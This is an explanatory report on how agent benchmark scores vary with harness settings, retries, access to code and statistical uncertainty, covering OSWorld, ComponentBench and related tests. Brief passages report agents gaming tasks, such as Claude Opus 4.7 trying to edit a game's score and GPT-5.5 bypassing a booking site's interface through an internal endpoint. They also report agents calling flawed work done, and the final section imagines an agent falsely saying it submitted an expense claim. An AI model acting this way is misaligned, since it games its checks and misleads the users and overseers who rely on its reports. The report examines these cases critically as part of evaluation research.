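In May 2026, Anthropic changed how it runs OSWorld-Verified. It fixed a bug that affected the zoom tool when the model batched its actions, and it raised the output limit from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens per turn. It then re-tested earlier models and concluded that it had been "underreporting OSWorld performance across our model families."

| Model | First published score | Score after the changes | Difference |
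|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | 82.8% | +4.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 79.6% | 85.4% | +5.8 |

The first score for Opus 4.7 comes from Vellum's *Claude Opus 4.7 Benchmarks Explained*, and the first score for Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic's system card for that model. Both of Mythos Preview's scores are averages of five runs with 100 steps and the same screen resolution. The gain of 5.8 points equals about 21 of the 361 tasks. Anthropic made the two changes together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

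The re-test matters most for comparisons. Opus 4.8 scored 83.4%, which is 5.4 points above Opus 4.7's old score but only 0.6 points above its new one. Most of the apparent progress would have come from the harness. Mythos 5 scored 85.0%, which is 5.4 points above Mythos Preview's old score but 0.4 points below its score under the same settings.

Rankings between companies also changed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at 78.7%, was slightly ahead of Opus 4.7's first score but is 4.1 points behind the new one. Anthropic used a published figure for GPT-5.5 instead of re-testing it, so similar repairs might raise that model's score too. Developers have much more reason to look for faults that lower their own scores than for faults that lower a competitor's.

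### The same model in different harnesses

Differences between harnesses can be much larger than this. WeaveBench is a set of 114 long tasks that require an agent to work across different interfaces. *LongHorizon-Harness* gives the official results for two models in four harnesses:

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 41.2% | 14.9% |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | 13.2% | 35.1% |
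| OpenClaw | 35.1% | 33.3% |
| Hermes Agent | 28.1% | 31.6% |

Each model did best in its own developer's harness and worst in the other company's. If both models are run in the same harness, the choice of harness can therefore change which one scores higher. Opus 4.7 led by 26 points in its own developer's harness and trailed by 22 in the other company's. In the two independent harnesses, the models scored within four points of each other. If the aim is to find out what each model can do, it makes more sense to compare their best results, 41.2% and 35.1%, than to use one harness for both.

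A harness can also divide the work among several model instances. In LongHorizon-Harness, one instance chooses the next subtask, a second carries it out and a third checks the result without being able to change anything. Only the checked results carry over to the next round, so the agent doesn't have to work from an ever-longer record of its actions. The harness raised the WeaveBench score of Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus from 51.8% to 80.7%. Both runs gave the agent administrator rights on the machine, which the official tests didn't, so neither score is directly comparable with those in the table.

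Time limits can have a similar effect. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the command-line tasks mentioned earlier, Opus 4.8 scored 74.6% in one harness and 82.7% in another at the same effort level. Anthropic found that at extra-high effort the first harness timed out about 2.7 times as often as the second, because of how it waits for commands to finish. The two runs also used different cloud services. A limit in minutes can also lower a model's score if the server is slow.

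### Retries and selection

Testers who run a task several times have to combine the results into one score. They can average the results of all the attempts, count the task as done if any attempt passes, or have the agent choose one attempt to submit.

The choice between reporting average completion and counting tasks completed at least once can affect the score as much as a new model. Anthropic ran Opus 4.8 three times on Toolathlon, a set of 108 office and web tasks that agents do through software tools. The model completed 59.9% of the tasks on average and 67.6% at least once. The higher figure shows what the model can sometimes do, but it overstates what users can expect because they have no grader to pick out the successful attempt.

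Agent S3 chose among its ten attempts without knowing their grades, so its 72.6% on OSWorld is a fair score for the whole system, but the system does about ten times the work of a single attempt. The score can't be higher than the share of tasks on which at least one of the ten attempts succeeds.

### Testing single interface elements

A completion rate doesn't show which part of the interface caused a failure. *ComponentBench* addresses this with very short tasks, each built around one of 97 types of interface element, such as a date picker or a slider. It has 30 tasks for each type, or 2,910 in total. In one task, a page shows three similar small tables, and the agent must filter the invoices table to show only late payments in euros, then click that table's Apply button. A checker confirms that the right filters are active and that the other two tables haven't changed.

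Guan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 Pro write the task specifications and Claude Code build the pages. A person then did every task twice, which exposed broken tasks and provided a human reference. On average, each task took this person 2.7 steps and 4.8 seconds.

The researchers ran six models with four ways of seeing the page and acting on it. Three are also used in OSWorld: a screenshot alone, a screenshot with numbered boxes, and a screenshot with the accessibility tree. With the boxes or the tree, the model selects an element by its label instead of giving coordinates. The fourth is Browser-Use, a separate harness that adds information from the page's code and allows several actions per turn.

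| Model | Screenshot only | Numbered boxes | Accessibility tree | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4% | 87.1% | 89.6% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.1% | 74.7% | 79.1% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.3% | 73.5% | 77.7% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.5% | 54.4% | 77.0% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.9% | 78.5% | 83.1% | 87.0% |

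GPT-5 mini ranks second with the accessibility tree and last with screenshots alone, a difference of 34 points. Models that already worked well from screenshots gained much less from the extra information, and GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with it. The first three columns use the same harness and 20-step budget, so the differences between them come from how the agent sees the page and selects its elements. Browser-Use changes several things at once, which makes its lead harder to explain.

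Sliders, splitters (the bars that resize two panels) and lists that users reorder by dragging were especially hard. The average pass rate on each was below 60%, although a person needs only one or two steps. Cluttered pages and tight spacing also widened the gap between results with the accessibility tree and results with screenshots alone.

Failures on single elements add up over a longer task. If a task has five such elements and an agent handles each one correctly 80% of the time, it will complete the task about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). This assumes that the errors are independent and that the agent can't recover from them. An agent that notices and corrects an error, such as a wrong date, will do better.

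The version of the application can also change the score. Wu, Tao and Guo (2026), in *A Decade in a Day*, kept the tasks, agent and checkers the same and changed only the application's version. They tested two models on six applications, and in all 12 combinations the newest version gave a higher score than the oldest. The largest gains were in QGIS, a mapping program, where Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 33% to 65%. The newer version of QGIS has clearer descriptions and single commands for jobs that used to take many steps.

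These agents acted by issuing programming commands, and a task counted as done if any of three attempts passed, so the results don't measure how much a redesigned menu would help or hurt an agent that clicks. They still show that a benchmark should record the version of every application it uses.

### How much of OSWorld needs the screen

Epoch AI found that an agent can complete about 15% of OSWorld's tasks using only a terminal. In some of these, the user asks the agent to use the command line, for example to close LibreOffice Writer after it freezes. In others, the terminal is optional, such as when an agent can install a VS Code extension either by clicking through the menus or by typing one command.

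In about another 30% of tasks, an agent can replace much of the clicking with a script. In one task, the user wants every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet filled with the value above it. The agent has to find out which spreadsheet is open, but a few lines of Python can do the rest.

Together, these two groups make up almost half of the benchmark. An agent can therefore raise its score by getting better at writing scripts, even if its clicking hasn't improved. Epoch AI notes that agents with code tools score considerably higher on the official leaderboard.

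An agent that the leaderboard labels as having no code tools may still run code, because it can use the mouse and keyboard to open a terminal window and type commands. Epoch AI observed Claude Sonnet 4 installing two Python packages for spreadsheets and data, although its harness had no code tools. Epoch AI did not count how often this happens.

Still, scripts can't explain most of the rise in scores. Claude Fable 5 scored 85.0% in Anthropic's own test, using mouse and keyboard actions. Even if it had completed every task in Epoch AI's two groups with scripts, it would still have had to complete almost three-quarters of the remaining tasks to reach that score, and most of those require using the screen.

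### Office work with and without code

A direct way to measure the effect of access to code is to run the same tasks twice, once through the screen and once through code. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports such a test, which the company ran in December 2026 on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. In each task, the agent gets a short brief and one or more files to edit.

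The agent receives only screenshots and acts only through clicks and keystrokes, without an accessibility tree, the document's underlying text or direct access to the files. It can't get around this by reading the page's code, because these applications draw much of their interface as an image. Most tasks allow 120 turns, with 50 more if the agent has to produce a second file, and every task has a two-hour limit. The agent can batch several actions in one turn.

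A fixed program then grades the saved files item by item. If the task is to fill in a spreadsheet total, the program might check that the right cell contains 200 and that the other cells haven't changed. It gives partial credit, so the average score is not the share of tasks fully completed.

| Agent | All 52 tasks | Without two line-following tasks | Cost with code, compared with the browser |
|---|---|---|---|
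| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 100% | About a third |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 99.9% | About half |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98% | 99.6% | About half |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97% | 99.5% | About half |

Most of the points the top agents lost were on two tasks that required following a drawn line. Opus 5.5 lost points only on those two tasks, where it earned about half of the credit. The ranking of the top four therefore depends almost entirely on how well they follow lines.

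Artificial Analysis examined why seven models lost points and found that misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of each model's losses. Five of the models, including Opus 5.5 and the small Claude Haiku 5.5, lost no points to mistakes in clicking, typing or saving. The agents usually reported the work as done despite their errors.

Retrying would have recovered only some of the lost points. For four models, between 29% and 54% of those points were on items the model got wrong in every attempt.

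For the second run, Artificial Analysis took away the browser and gave the agents the files and three tools, for running code, viewing an image and finishing. The briefs stayed the same, even where they mentioned an action in the Office interface such as Ctrl+X. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher, recovering nearly all the points they had lost in the browser. This is presumably because the agents could use code to read exact values and positions from a file instead of estimating them from a picture.

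Code was also much cheaper than the browser. An attempt by Terra cost $0.087 with code and $0.17 in the browser, while an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $0.94 with code and $2.90 in the browser. On 25 longer banking tasks, with a median of ten source files per task, code cut the cost by about 80% for Terra and 90% for GPT-6 Luna.

The company tried to make the office tasks harder by removing shortcuts and adding more of what agents had failed at, but it found no fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use. This is good evidence that the best agents can now do ordinary office work through a screen. But it doesn't cover dragging, which none of the 15 browser tools allows and which was one of the main weaknesses in *ComponentBench*. The *ComponentBench* results are from older models, so it would be useful to run the late-2026 models on the same tasks.

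### Should code count as computer use?

Epoch AI considers terminal tasks appropriate in a benchmark of general computer use, because using a terminal is part of using a computer. Someone who wants the blank cells in a spreadsheet filled in also probably doesn't care whether the agent does it by clicking or by running a script. Forbidding the script would make the agent slower and more expensive without improving the spreadsheet.

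In *Computer use is far from solved* (2026), Steelman Labs, which is developing a model for controlling screens, argues instead that agents mostly avoid the interface because they are bad at using it. Its examples come from OSWorld 2.0. To book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 read the website's source code, found the internal address that handles reservations and sent its request there. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus bought a train ticket in a similar way. In another task, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to change a game's score directly instead of playing the game. Steelman Labs says agents bypassed the intended method in most tasks but doesn't give a count.

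It makes three main arguments:

- Some work is possible only through the interface.
- Going around the interface can have unexpected side effects, because the software wasn't designed for it.
- Clicking a button should be cheaper and more reliable than working out how to avoid it.

The first argument is sound. A hospital's record system may be usable only through its screen interface, and a score that depends on scripts would be a poor guide to how an agent would do there. The second is plausible too, since a booking page may show a warning or require a confirmation that a direct request skips.

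The December test contradicts the third argument, at least for office files, where code was cheaper and slightly more accurate. But the agents in that test received the files directly. Working out how an unfamiliar website handles its bookings takes more effort than opening a spreadsheet in Python, so clicking may still be cheaper on such sites.

A grader should fail an agent that uses code to change a game's score instead of playing the game, whether or not code counts as computer use. A script that fills in a spreadsheet is different because it produces what the user asked for.

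For the other cases, the right rule depends on where the agent will work. A company that plans to give an agent a terminal should look at scores with code, and one whose software can only be used through a screen should look at scores without it. Benchmark developers can publish both scores, as Artificial Analysis did. For the screen-only score to be meaningful, they have to block terminals and direct requests to websites as well as leave out the code tools.

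### Settings to disclose

Many published scores come with few of these details. Steel.dev lists 82.0% on OSWorld-Verified for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, for example, with no stated step budget, number of runs or harness settings. A developer who publishes a score should disclose:

- the exact model and its reasoning effort, and whether users get that effort level by default;
- the harness and its version, including any additional models that plan, check the work or choose between attempts;
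- the step budget, the number of actions allowed per step and any time limit;
- the output limit per turn, and how many attempts ended because they reached one of the limits;
- the screen resolution, the size of the images the model receives and any tools for zooming or cropping;
- any other information about the screen, such as an accessibility tree, numbered boxes or the page source;
- whether the agent can run code, open files directly, use the internet or act as an administrator;
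- the version of each application;
- the number of attempts per task and how they become one score;
- whether the score includes partial credit, which isn't always obvious: Anthropic calls Claude Opus 5's 70.57% on OSWorld 2.0 a "first-attempt success rate", but it is probably a partial score;
- separate results with and without code, if the agent can use it;
- any changes since the developer's previous report, with new scores for the older models under the same settings.

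## Repeating runs: reliability and statistical uncertainty

An agent can complete a task on one run and fail it on the next, even with the same model, harness and starting state. Language models choose their words partly at random, and the agent can get a different screenshot if a window opens half a second later. A completion rate from one run per task doesn't show whether the agent would succeed at the same tasks again. It also has a margin of error, which developers rarely publish.

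### pass@k and pass^k

Researchers use two measures for repeated runs. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. When k is 1, both equal the ordinary completion rate. If a tester runs a task n times and the agent succeeds c times, the estimates for that task are:

```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

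C(a, b) = number of ways to choose b items out of a
          (0 if b is larger than a)
```

C(n, k) is the number of sets of k runs that the tester could pick from the n runs. pass^k is the share of those sets that contain only successes, and pass@k is the share that contain at least one. The benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks.

Suppose an agent attempts three tasks four times each:

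| Task | Successes | pass@2 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a folder | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Fill in a form | 3 of 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Book a room | 1 of 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average | 66.7% | 83.3% | 50% |

Four runs make six possible pairs. For the form task, three of the six pairs exclude the failed run, so pass^2 is 0.5. For the room task, three pairs include the one success, so pass@2 is also 0.5.

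With k = 4, pass@4 is 100% and pass^4 is 33.3%. A developer could therefore report the same twelve attempts as 100%, 67% or 33%, so readers need to know both the measure and k to interpret the figure.

### Failures cluster by task

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) reports repeated runs of several agents on OSWorld. Agent S3 with GPT-5 completed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% every time. It therefore failed about 22% in every run and completed about 42% in some runs but not others. Yutori's copy of the official leaderboard gives the same combination an average of 62.6% over ten runs, which doesn't show how many tasks it completed always, sometimes or never.

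Still, 36% is much better than the average suggests. If every task had a 62.6% chance of success and the runs were independent, the agent would succeed ten times in a row on less than 1% of tasks. The same gap appears with three runs:

| Model | Average completion rate | Expected pass^3 if all tasks were equally hard | Measured pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 34.6% | 61.2% |
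| GPT-5 in Agent S3 | 57.6% | 19.1% | 45.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 13.1% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B in Agent S3 | 32.9% | 3.6% | 22.2% |

The third column is the average multiplied by itself three times. It is too low because an agent almost always completes many of the tasks and almost always fails others, either because those tasks are hard or because they are faulty.

Dividing pass^3 by the average success rate gives the chance that, if one run of a task succeeded, the other two did as well. It is 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 79% for GPT-5 and 70% for Kimi K2.5. Seeing an agent complete a task once is therefore good evidence that it will complete the same task again, but users still have reason to check later runs.

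### Repeated runs of newer models

*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest late-2026 evidence on a desktop benchmark. It ran GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort five times on 50 OSWorld tasks. The model completed 42 tasks in all five runs, two tasks in four runs, and six tasks in none. Its pass@5 was therefore 88% and its pass^5 was 84%, a gap of 4 points, compared with 42 points for Agent S3.

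The two gaps aren't fully comparable. Agent S3 had ten runs in which it could fail, and Aggarwal and colleagues chose their 50 tasks from the 295 left after screening out those that depend on the internet, which removes one source of variation. Even so, the newer agent looks far more consistent. It now fails mostly on tasks that it never completes, so retrying would hardly help.

An agent can get the same result on every run while behaving differently. In a task to tidy up film titles in a spreadsheet, GPT-6 Astra sent 7, 6, 5, 6 and 2 batches of actions in its five runs and passed each time. In the longest run it entered formulas row by row, and in the shortest it filled the whole column at once.

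Aggarwal and colleagues also cut the delay between an action and the next screenshot from two or three seconds to less than 0.03 seconds. The number of tasks with mixed results rose from two to five. The increase may be due to chance, but a screenshot taken that quickly can miss a dialog that is still opening.

Results seem to vary more between runs when tasks are long. In *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 106 tasks in business web applications, and most of the tasks take more than 100 steps. Taking the best of three attempts raised the partial scores of four models by about 8 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted one task, handling a staff grievance, three times from the same starting state and earned 0%, 21% and 68% of the points. Shi and colleagues attribute such swings to early choices. An agent that spends 50 steps struggling with an unfamiliar form, for example,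 may not have enough steps left to finish the task. The models they tested date from the first half of 2026, so newer ones may do better.

Agents that work through software tools instead of a screen show how differently two models can hold up. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes:

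| Model | Average completion rate | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi K3 by 9 points on average and by 30 points on pass^20, the chance that an agent completes a task in all 20 of 20 runs. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the tasks at least once. Some of the inconsistency may come from the AI model that played the customer in these tests, because its replies can vary too.

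An agent's total score can also stay the same between runs while the outcomes of individual tasks change. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), another test of tool-using agents, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 of 555 tasks in two successive rounds, but 30 tasks changed outcome between them. Over three rounds, it passed an average of 85.5% of the tasks, but only 78.2% in all three. Guan and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini twice on 278 of their interface tasks, using screenshots alone. It scored 52.5% both times, although about 48 tasks changed outcome.

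### Testing a change task by task

To find out what makes agents inconsistent, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed one condition at a time and ran each task three times under each condition. They compared the conditions with two paired tests, which use the change on each task instead of the totals.

McNemar's test counts the tasks that cross the line between reliable and unreliable, where reliable means three successes out of three:

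```
chi-squared = (b − c)² / (b + c)

b = tasks that became reliable
c = tasks that stopped being reliable
```

If the change had no effect, about as many tasks should switch from success to failure as from failure to success. A McNemar statistic above 3.84 would then occur by chance less than 5% of the time. A net loss of 20 tasks passes this threshold if up to 104 tasks changed status, while a net loss of 10 passes only if up to 26 did.

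Unlike McNemar's test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the change when a task goes from one success to two. It ranks tasks by the size of the change in their number of successes, then checks whether the improved tasks have a larger share of the rank total than chance would give them.

The study makes 24 comparisons with two tests each. Even if nothing had any effect, two or three of those 48 tests would probably pass the 5% threshold, so a single borderline result deserves little weight. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, can adjust for multiple comparisons by requiring stronger evidence.

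### Randomness and the look of the screen

An obvious remedy for inconsistency is to remove the randomness. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero. They also made the model's calculations independent of the other requests that the server was handling. In a further condition, the agent also had to follow one fixed plan in every run. Each cell gives the average completion rate and then pass^3:

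| Model | Normal | No randomness | No randomness, fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9% / 22.2% | 29.3% / 16.6% | 31.3% / 21.9% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% / 12.5% | 25.9% / 18.0% | 26.2% / 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3% / 15.2% | 29.0% / 20.5% | 26.4% / 16.9% |

This helped OpenCUA and UI-TARS but made Qwen worse, with a net loss of 20 reliable tasks. No model became fully repeatable. The remaining variation presumably comes from the computer, for example from how quickly programs respond.

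*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a reason to distrust such gains. A model at temperature zero always makes its most likely choice. In a simple case, this raises a 60% chance of answering a question correctly to 100% and lowers a 40% chance to 0%. If the original chances were spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, the model would become more consistent without getting any better, with pass^3 rising from 25% to 50% while the average stayed at 50%. If the model's most likely choice is often wrong, as may have happened with Qwen, the average falls.

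In the next experiment, the researchers changed the desktop's wallpaper, cursor size, icons, time zone and the position of the dock (the bar that holds the program icons). Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost a net 20 reliable tasks, and its pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5 lost a net 10, which was not statistically significant, and Kimi K2.5 hardly changed. The researchers call all the changes cosmetic, but the time zone could matter in tasks that involve dates. Still, real users' desktops differ far more than this, so pass^3 on identical virtual machines probably overestimates reliability across users.

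### Clearer instructions, feedback and plans

Ambiguous instructions turned out to matter more, at least for GPT-5. The researchers gave GPT-5 each instruction together with the checker's code and asked it to add whatever the checker required but the instruction left out. The table shows the results of this and the related experiments, again as the average and then pass^3:

| Condition | GPT-5 in Agent S3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
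|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 57.6% / 45.4% | 70.2% / 61.2% | 50.8% / 35.7% |
| Clarified instructions | 68.1% / 57.6% | 73.1% / 67.3% | 55.5% / 38.2% |
| Up to five retries, told only that it failed | 64.5% / 55.7% | 73.2% / 66.8% | 62.3% / 49.6% |
| Up to five retries, told what was wrong | 73.0% / 63.2% | 77.4% / 70.6% | 72.7% / 63.4% |
| Clarified, with a plan from earlier runs | 71.0% / 61.8% | 71.3% / 63.2% | 56.7% / 43.5% |
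| Clarified, with a revised plan | 72.5% / 65.1% | 73.0% / 66.2% | 56.3% / 42.4% |

Clarifying the instructions raised GPT-5's average by more than 10 points, but some of the gain has little to do with ambiguity. In one task, the user asks for five addresses, but the faulty checker accepts only three. The clarified instruction asks for three. In another, the user wants a researcher's details from Google Scholar added to a table. The clarified version gives the profile page's URL, so the agent no longer has to find it.

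The rewriting also introduced some errors. A request to brighten a dim image became a request to darken it, because the checker's function had a misleading name. The team corrected 25 of the 361 instructions by hand because 20 had become impossible and five had become trivial.

In the retries with feedback, an AI model plays the user and has information about what the checker expects. The exchange can resemble a normal conversation. For example, GPT-5 was asked to make Times New Roman the default font but changed it only for the open document. The simulated user explained that the change should apply to all new documents, and the next attempt passed. In another task, however, the simulated user gave the exact name and value of the setting to change. Real users can often say what is wrong with a result, but few could give that much detail, so these scores are probably closer to an upper limit.

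The plans came from comparing successful and failed runs of the same task. They helped GPT-5 and, to a lesser extent, Kimi K2.5. Claude got worse with the first plan and ended up about where it started with the second. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect this is because Claude often works through code, whose effects don't show in the screenshots used to write the plans. The method also relied on the true grades of the earlier runs, which an ordinary user wouldn't have.

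### The margin of error on one score

A benchmark's tasks are a small selection from everything people might ask an agent to do. Another selection of equal difficulty would give a somewhat different score. Miller recommends treating the tasks as a random sample, which gives the standard formula:

```
standard error = sqrt( p × (1 − p) / n )
95% interval   = p ± 1.96 × standard error

p = completion rate, from one run per task
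n = number of tasks
```

A score of 86% on 361 tasks has a standard error of 1.83 points and a 95% margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. The best score in *OSWorld 2.0*, 20.6% on 108 tasks, has a margin of about 7.6 points.

Yutori's copy of the leaderboard has a column for the standard deviation between runs. It shows 0.0 for Claude Fable 5 (86.0%) and Claude Opus 5 (83.4%), but each model had only one run, so there was no variation to measure and the 0.0 is not evidence of precision. Most entries on the leaderboard also had only one run.

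The formula is limited because OSWorld's tasks are not a random sample and the interval leaves out grading errors and differences in settings. The interval is also too narrow when tasks come in related groups, such as those from WebArena's 241 templates. At a score of 50% on WebArena's 812 tasks, the margin is 3.4 points if all the tasks are independent, but about 6.3 points if tasks from the same template always pass or fail together. The actual margin is somewhere between, and Miller's formula for clustered standard errors estimates it from the data. On one reading test, the clustered standard error was three times the simple one.

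### Variation between tasks and between runs

The margin of error combines two kinds of variation. Repeating the runs reduces only one of them:

```
variance of the average score = (T + R / K) / n

T = variance between tasks in the agent's chance of success
R = average variance between runs of the same task
K = runs per task
n = number of tasks
```

Agent S3's ten leaderboard runs with GPT-5 show roughly how much uncertainty comes from variation between runs and how much from the choice of tasks. For a score of 62.6% on 361 tasks, the standard error of one run is about 2.5 points, including both sources. The scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, so subtracting the variances leaves a standard error of about 2.1 points from the choice of tasks. Averaging all ten runs therefore reduces the 95% margin of error only from about 5 points to about 4.

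Repeats help even less with a very consistent agent. For GPT-6 Astra on the 50 tasks, variation between runs accounts for about 7% of the total variance. Its completion rate of 87.2% has a margin of error of about 9 points whether it runs each task once or five times. Aggarwal and colleagues give its average partial score as 90.8 ± 1.8%, but the 1.8 is the standard deviation between runs. It reflects how much the score would vary if GPT-6 Astra repeated these 50 tasks, and can't be used to estimate how it would do on others.

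*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) criticizes using variation between runs as the only measure of uncertainty. This variation is the right measure for someone who cares only about the tasks in the test, such as a company that checks the same ten procedures after every update.

Counting repeated attempts as extra tasks is a related mistake. Anthropic's 85.0% for Claude Fable 5 is an average of five runs, or about 1,800 attempts. Treating these as 1,800 separate tasks gives a margin of error of 1.7 points. The correct margin is probably between 3 and 3.6 points, because the attempts cover only 361 different tasks.

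Variation between runs still matters when the differences between agents are small. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents on a set of software repair tasks. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, and they warn that a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise. Developers can also inflate their results by reporting only their best run. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of five runs will on average be about 1.7 points above the true mean.

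### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

If two agents attempt the same tasks, the difficulty of the tasks affects both, and much of it cancels out in a task-by-task comparison. Only the tasks on which exactly one agent succeeds affect the difference:

```
difference     = (b − c) / n
standard error = sqrt( b + c − (b − c)² / n ) / n

b = tasks that only agent A completes
c = tasks that only agent B completes
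```

In the first round of *CRM-Agent-Bench*, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each passed 451 of the 555 tasks. An unpaired comparison of any two has a margin of error of 4.6 percentage points. Pairing, which means comparing their results task by task, reduces that margin. The two OpenAI models had different results on 78 tasks, which gives a paired margin of 3.1 points. Each of them differed from Claude Sonnet 5 on 108 tasks, which gives a margin of 3.7 points. Pairing helps most when two models fail on the same tasks, as successive versions from one developer often do.

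A paired comparison, which compares two agents task by task, can reveal a difference that is unclear from their totals. On *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 completed about 22 of 108 tasks and GPT-5.5 about 14. In an unpaired comparison, the difference is 7 percentage points, with a margin of error of 10. If GPT-5.5 completed nothing that Claude failed, the agents differed on eight tasks, all in Claude's favor, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. But if Claude alone completed 15 tasks and GPT-5.5 alone completed seven, the totals would be the same and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). Readers can't tell which case applies unless the developers publish the result for each task.

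Wang estimated the gain from pairing and repeating on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The table shows the smallest difference between two typical models that would count as statistically significant:

| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 2 to 4 points |

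Wang also found that, with one run per task, the margin of error on a paired difference is usually about the same as the margin on a single model's score. Readers who have only the total scores can use this as a rule of thumb. The evidence comes from programming, mathematics and similar tests, but the *CRM-Agent-Bench* figures roughly fit. On OSWorld, the rule gives a margin of about 3.6 points for scores near 86%, so the 2.6-point gap between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 doesn't establish which is better.

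### How many tasks and runs a claim needs

Miller gives a formula for planning a comparison. For the usual standard, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, it is:

```
n = 7.85 × (D + RA / K + RB / K) / d²

n      = number of tasks
D      = variance between tasks in the true difference between the agents
RA, RB = variance between runs for agents A and B
K      = runs per task for each agent
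d      = difference to detect (0.03 for 3 points)
```

With one run each, the expression in parentheses is roughly the share of tasks on which exactly one agent succeeds. That share was between 14% and 20% in the *CRM-Agent-Bench* comparisons above. The following estimates assume 10% to 20% for comparisons and a score near 86% for single agents:

| Claim | Tasks needed, one run each |
|---|---|
| An agent's completion rate, within 5 points | About 190 |
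| An agent's completion rate, within 2 points | About 1,200 |
| One agent is better, if the true gap is 10 points | 80 to 160 |
| One agent is better, if the true gap is 5 points | 310 to 630 |
| One agent is better, if the true gap is 3 points | 870 to 1,700 |

OSWorld's 361 tasks are enough to detect a gap of about 5 to 7 points, and the 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* are enough to detect a gap of about 9 to 12 points, but many announced improvements are smaller.

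Repeating the runs can make up for a shortage of tasks if the agents are inconsistent. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one run to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. For agents as consistent as GPT-6 Astra, the money is better spent on more tasks. A pilot with three or four runs of a few dozen tasks will show whether an agent is inconsistent enough to justify repeated runs.

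Measuring reliability requires repeated runs of each task, no matter how many tasks there are. To report pass^10, a tester has to run every task at least ten times. The number of runs also limits how precisely a tester can estimate the completion rate on a particular task. An agent that completes a task 90% of the time has a 59% chance of completing it five times in a row, so five successes don't rule out a failure rate of one in ten.

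## Grading long tasks: partial credit and full completion

Most of the completion rates so far count each attempt as a 1 or a 0. This loses little information on a two-minute task, where not much happens between starting and finishing, but it loses a lot on a two-hour task. An agent that never opens the expense system scores 0, and so does one that fills in a long claim correctly except for one account code.

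Long tasks also push completion rates towards zero, because every extra requirement is another chance to fail. Suppose a task has 27 requirements and the agent has the same independent chance of meeting each one:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 27 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 6% |
| 95% | 25% |
| 98% | 58% |
| 99% | 76% |

An agent that improves from getting 80% of steps right to 90% has halved its mistakes, but its 6% completion rate makes it look barely more useful than before.

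*AgentBoard* (2024), an early benchmark of multi-step agents, reported a "progress rate" alongside the success rate. The progress rate measures the closest the agent came to the goal at any point in the attempt. Most newer benchmarks use a partial score, which gives credit for each checkpoint the agent met.

### An unsubmitted claim

*RSIAgent* (2026), a study of agents that improve by exploring, writes out the partial score for OSWorld 2.0:

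```
partial score = (s1 + s2 + ... + sN) / N × 100%

si = share of the points on task i that the agent earned
N  = number of tasks
```

A task counts towards the completion rate only if the agent earns every point. Suppose a user asks an agent to file an expense claim, and the task has 27 checkpoints of equal weight. The agent finds the receipts, converts the currencies, picks the right account codes and attaches the documents. It meets 26 checkpoints but never presses Submit. Its partial score for the task is 26/27, or 96.3%. If it scored the same on every task in the benchmark, it would have an average partial score of 96.3% and a completion rate of 0%.

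The user has no claim on file and will get no money. How bad that is depends on what the agent reports. If it says it left a draft, the user can finish the job with one click, but if it says it submitted the claim, the user may not find out otherwise until after the deadline.

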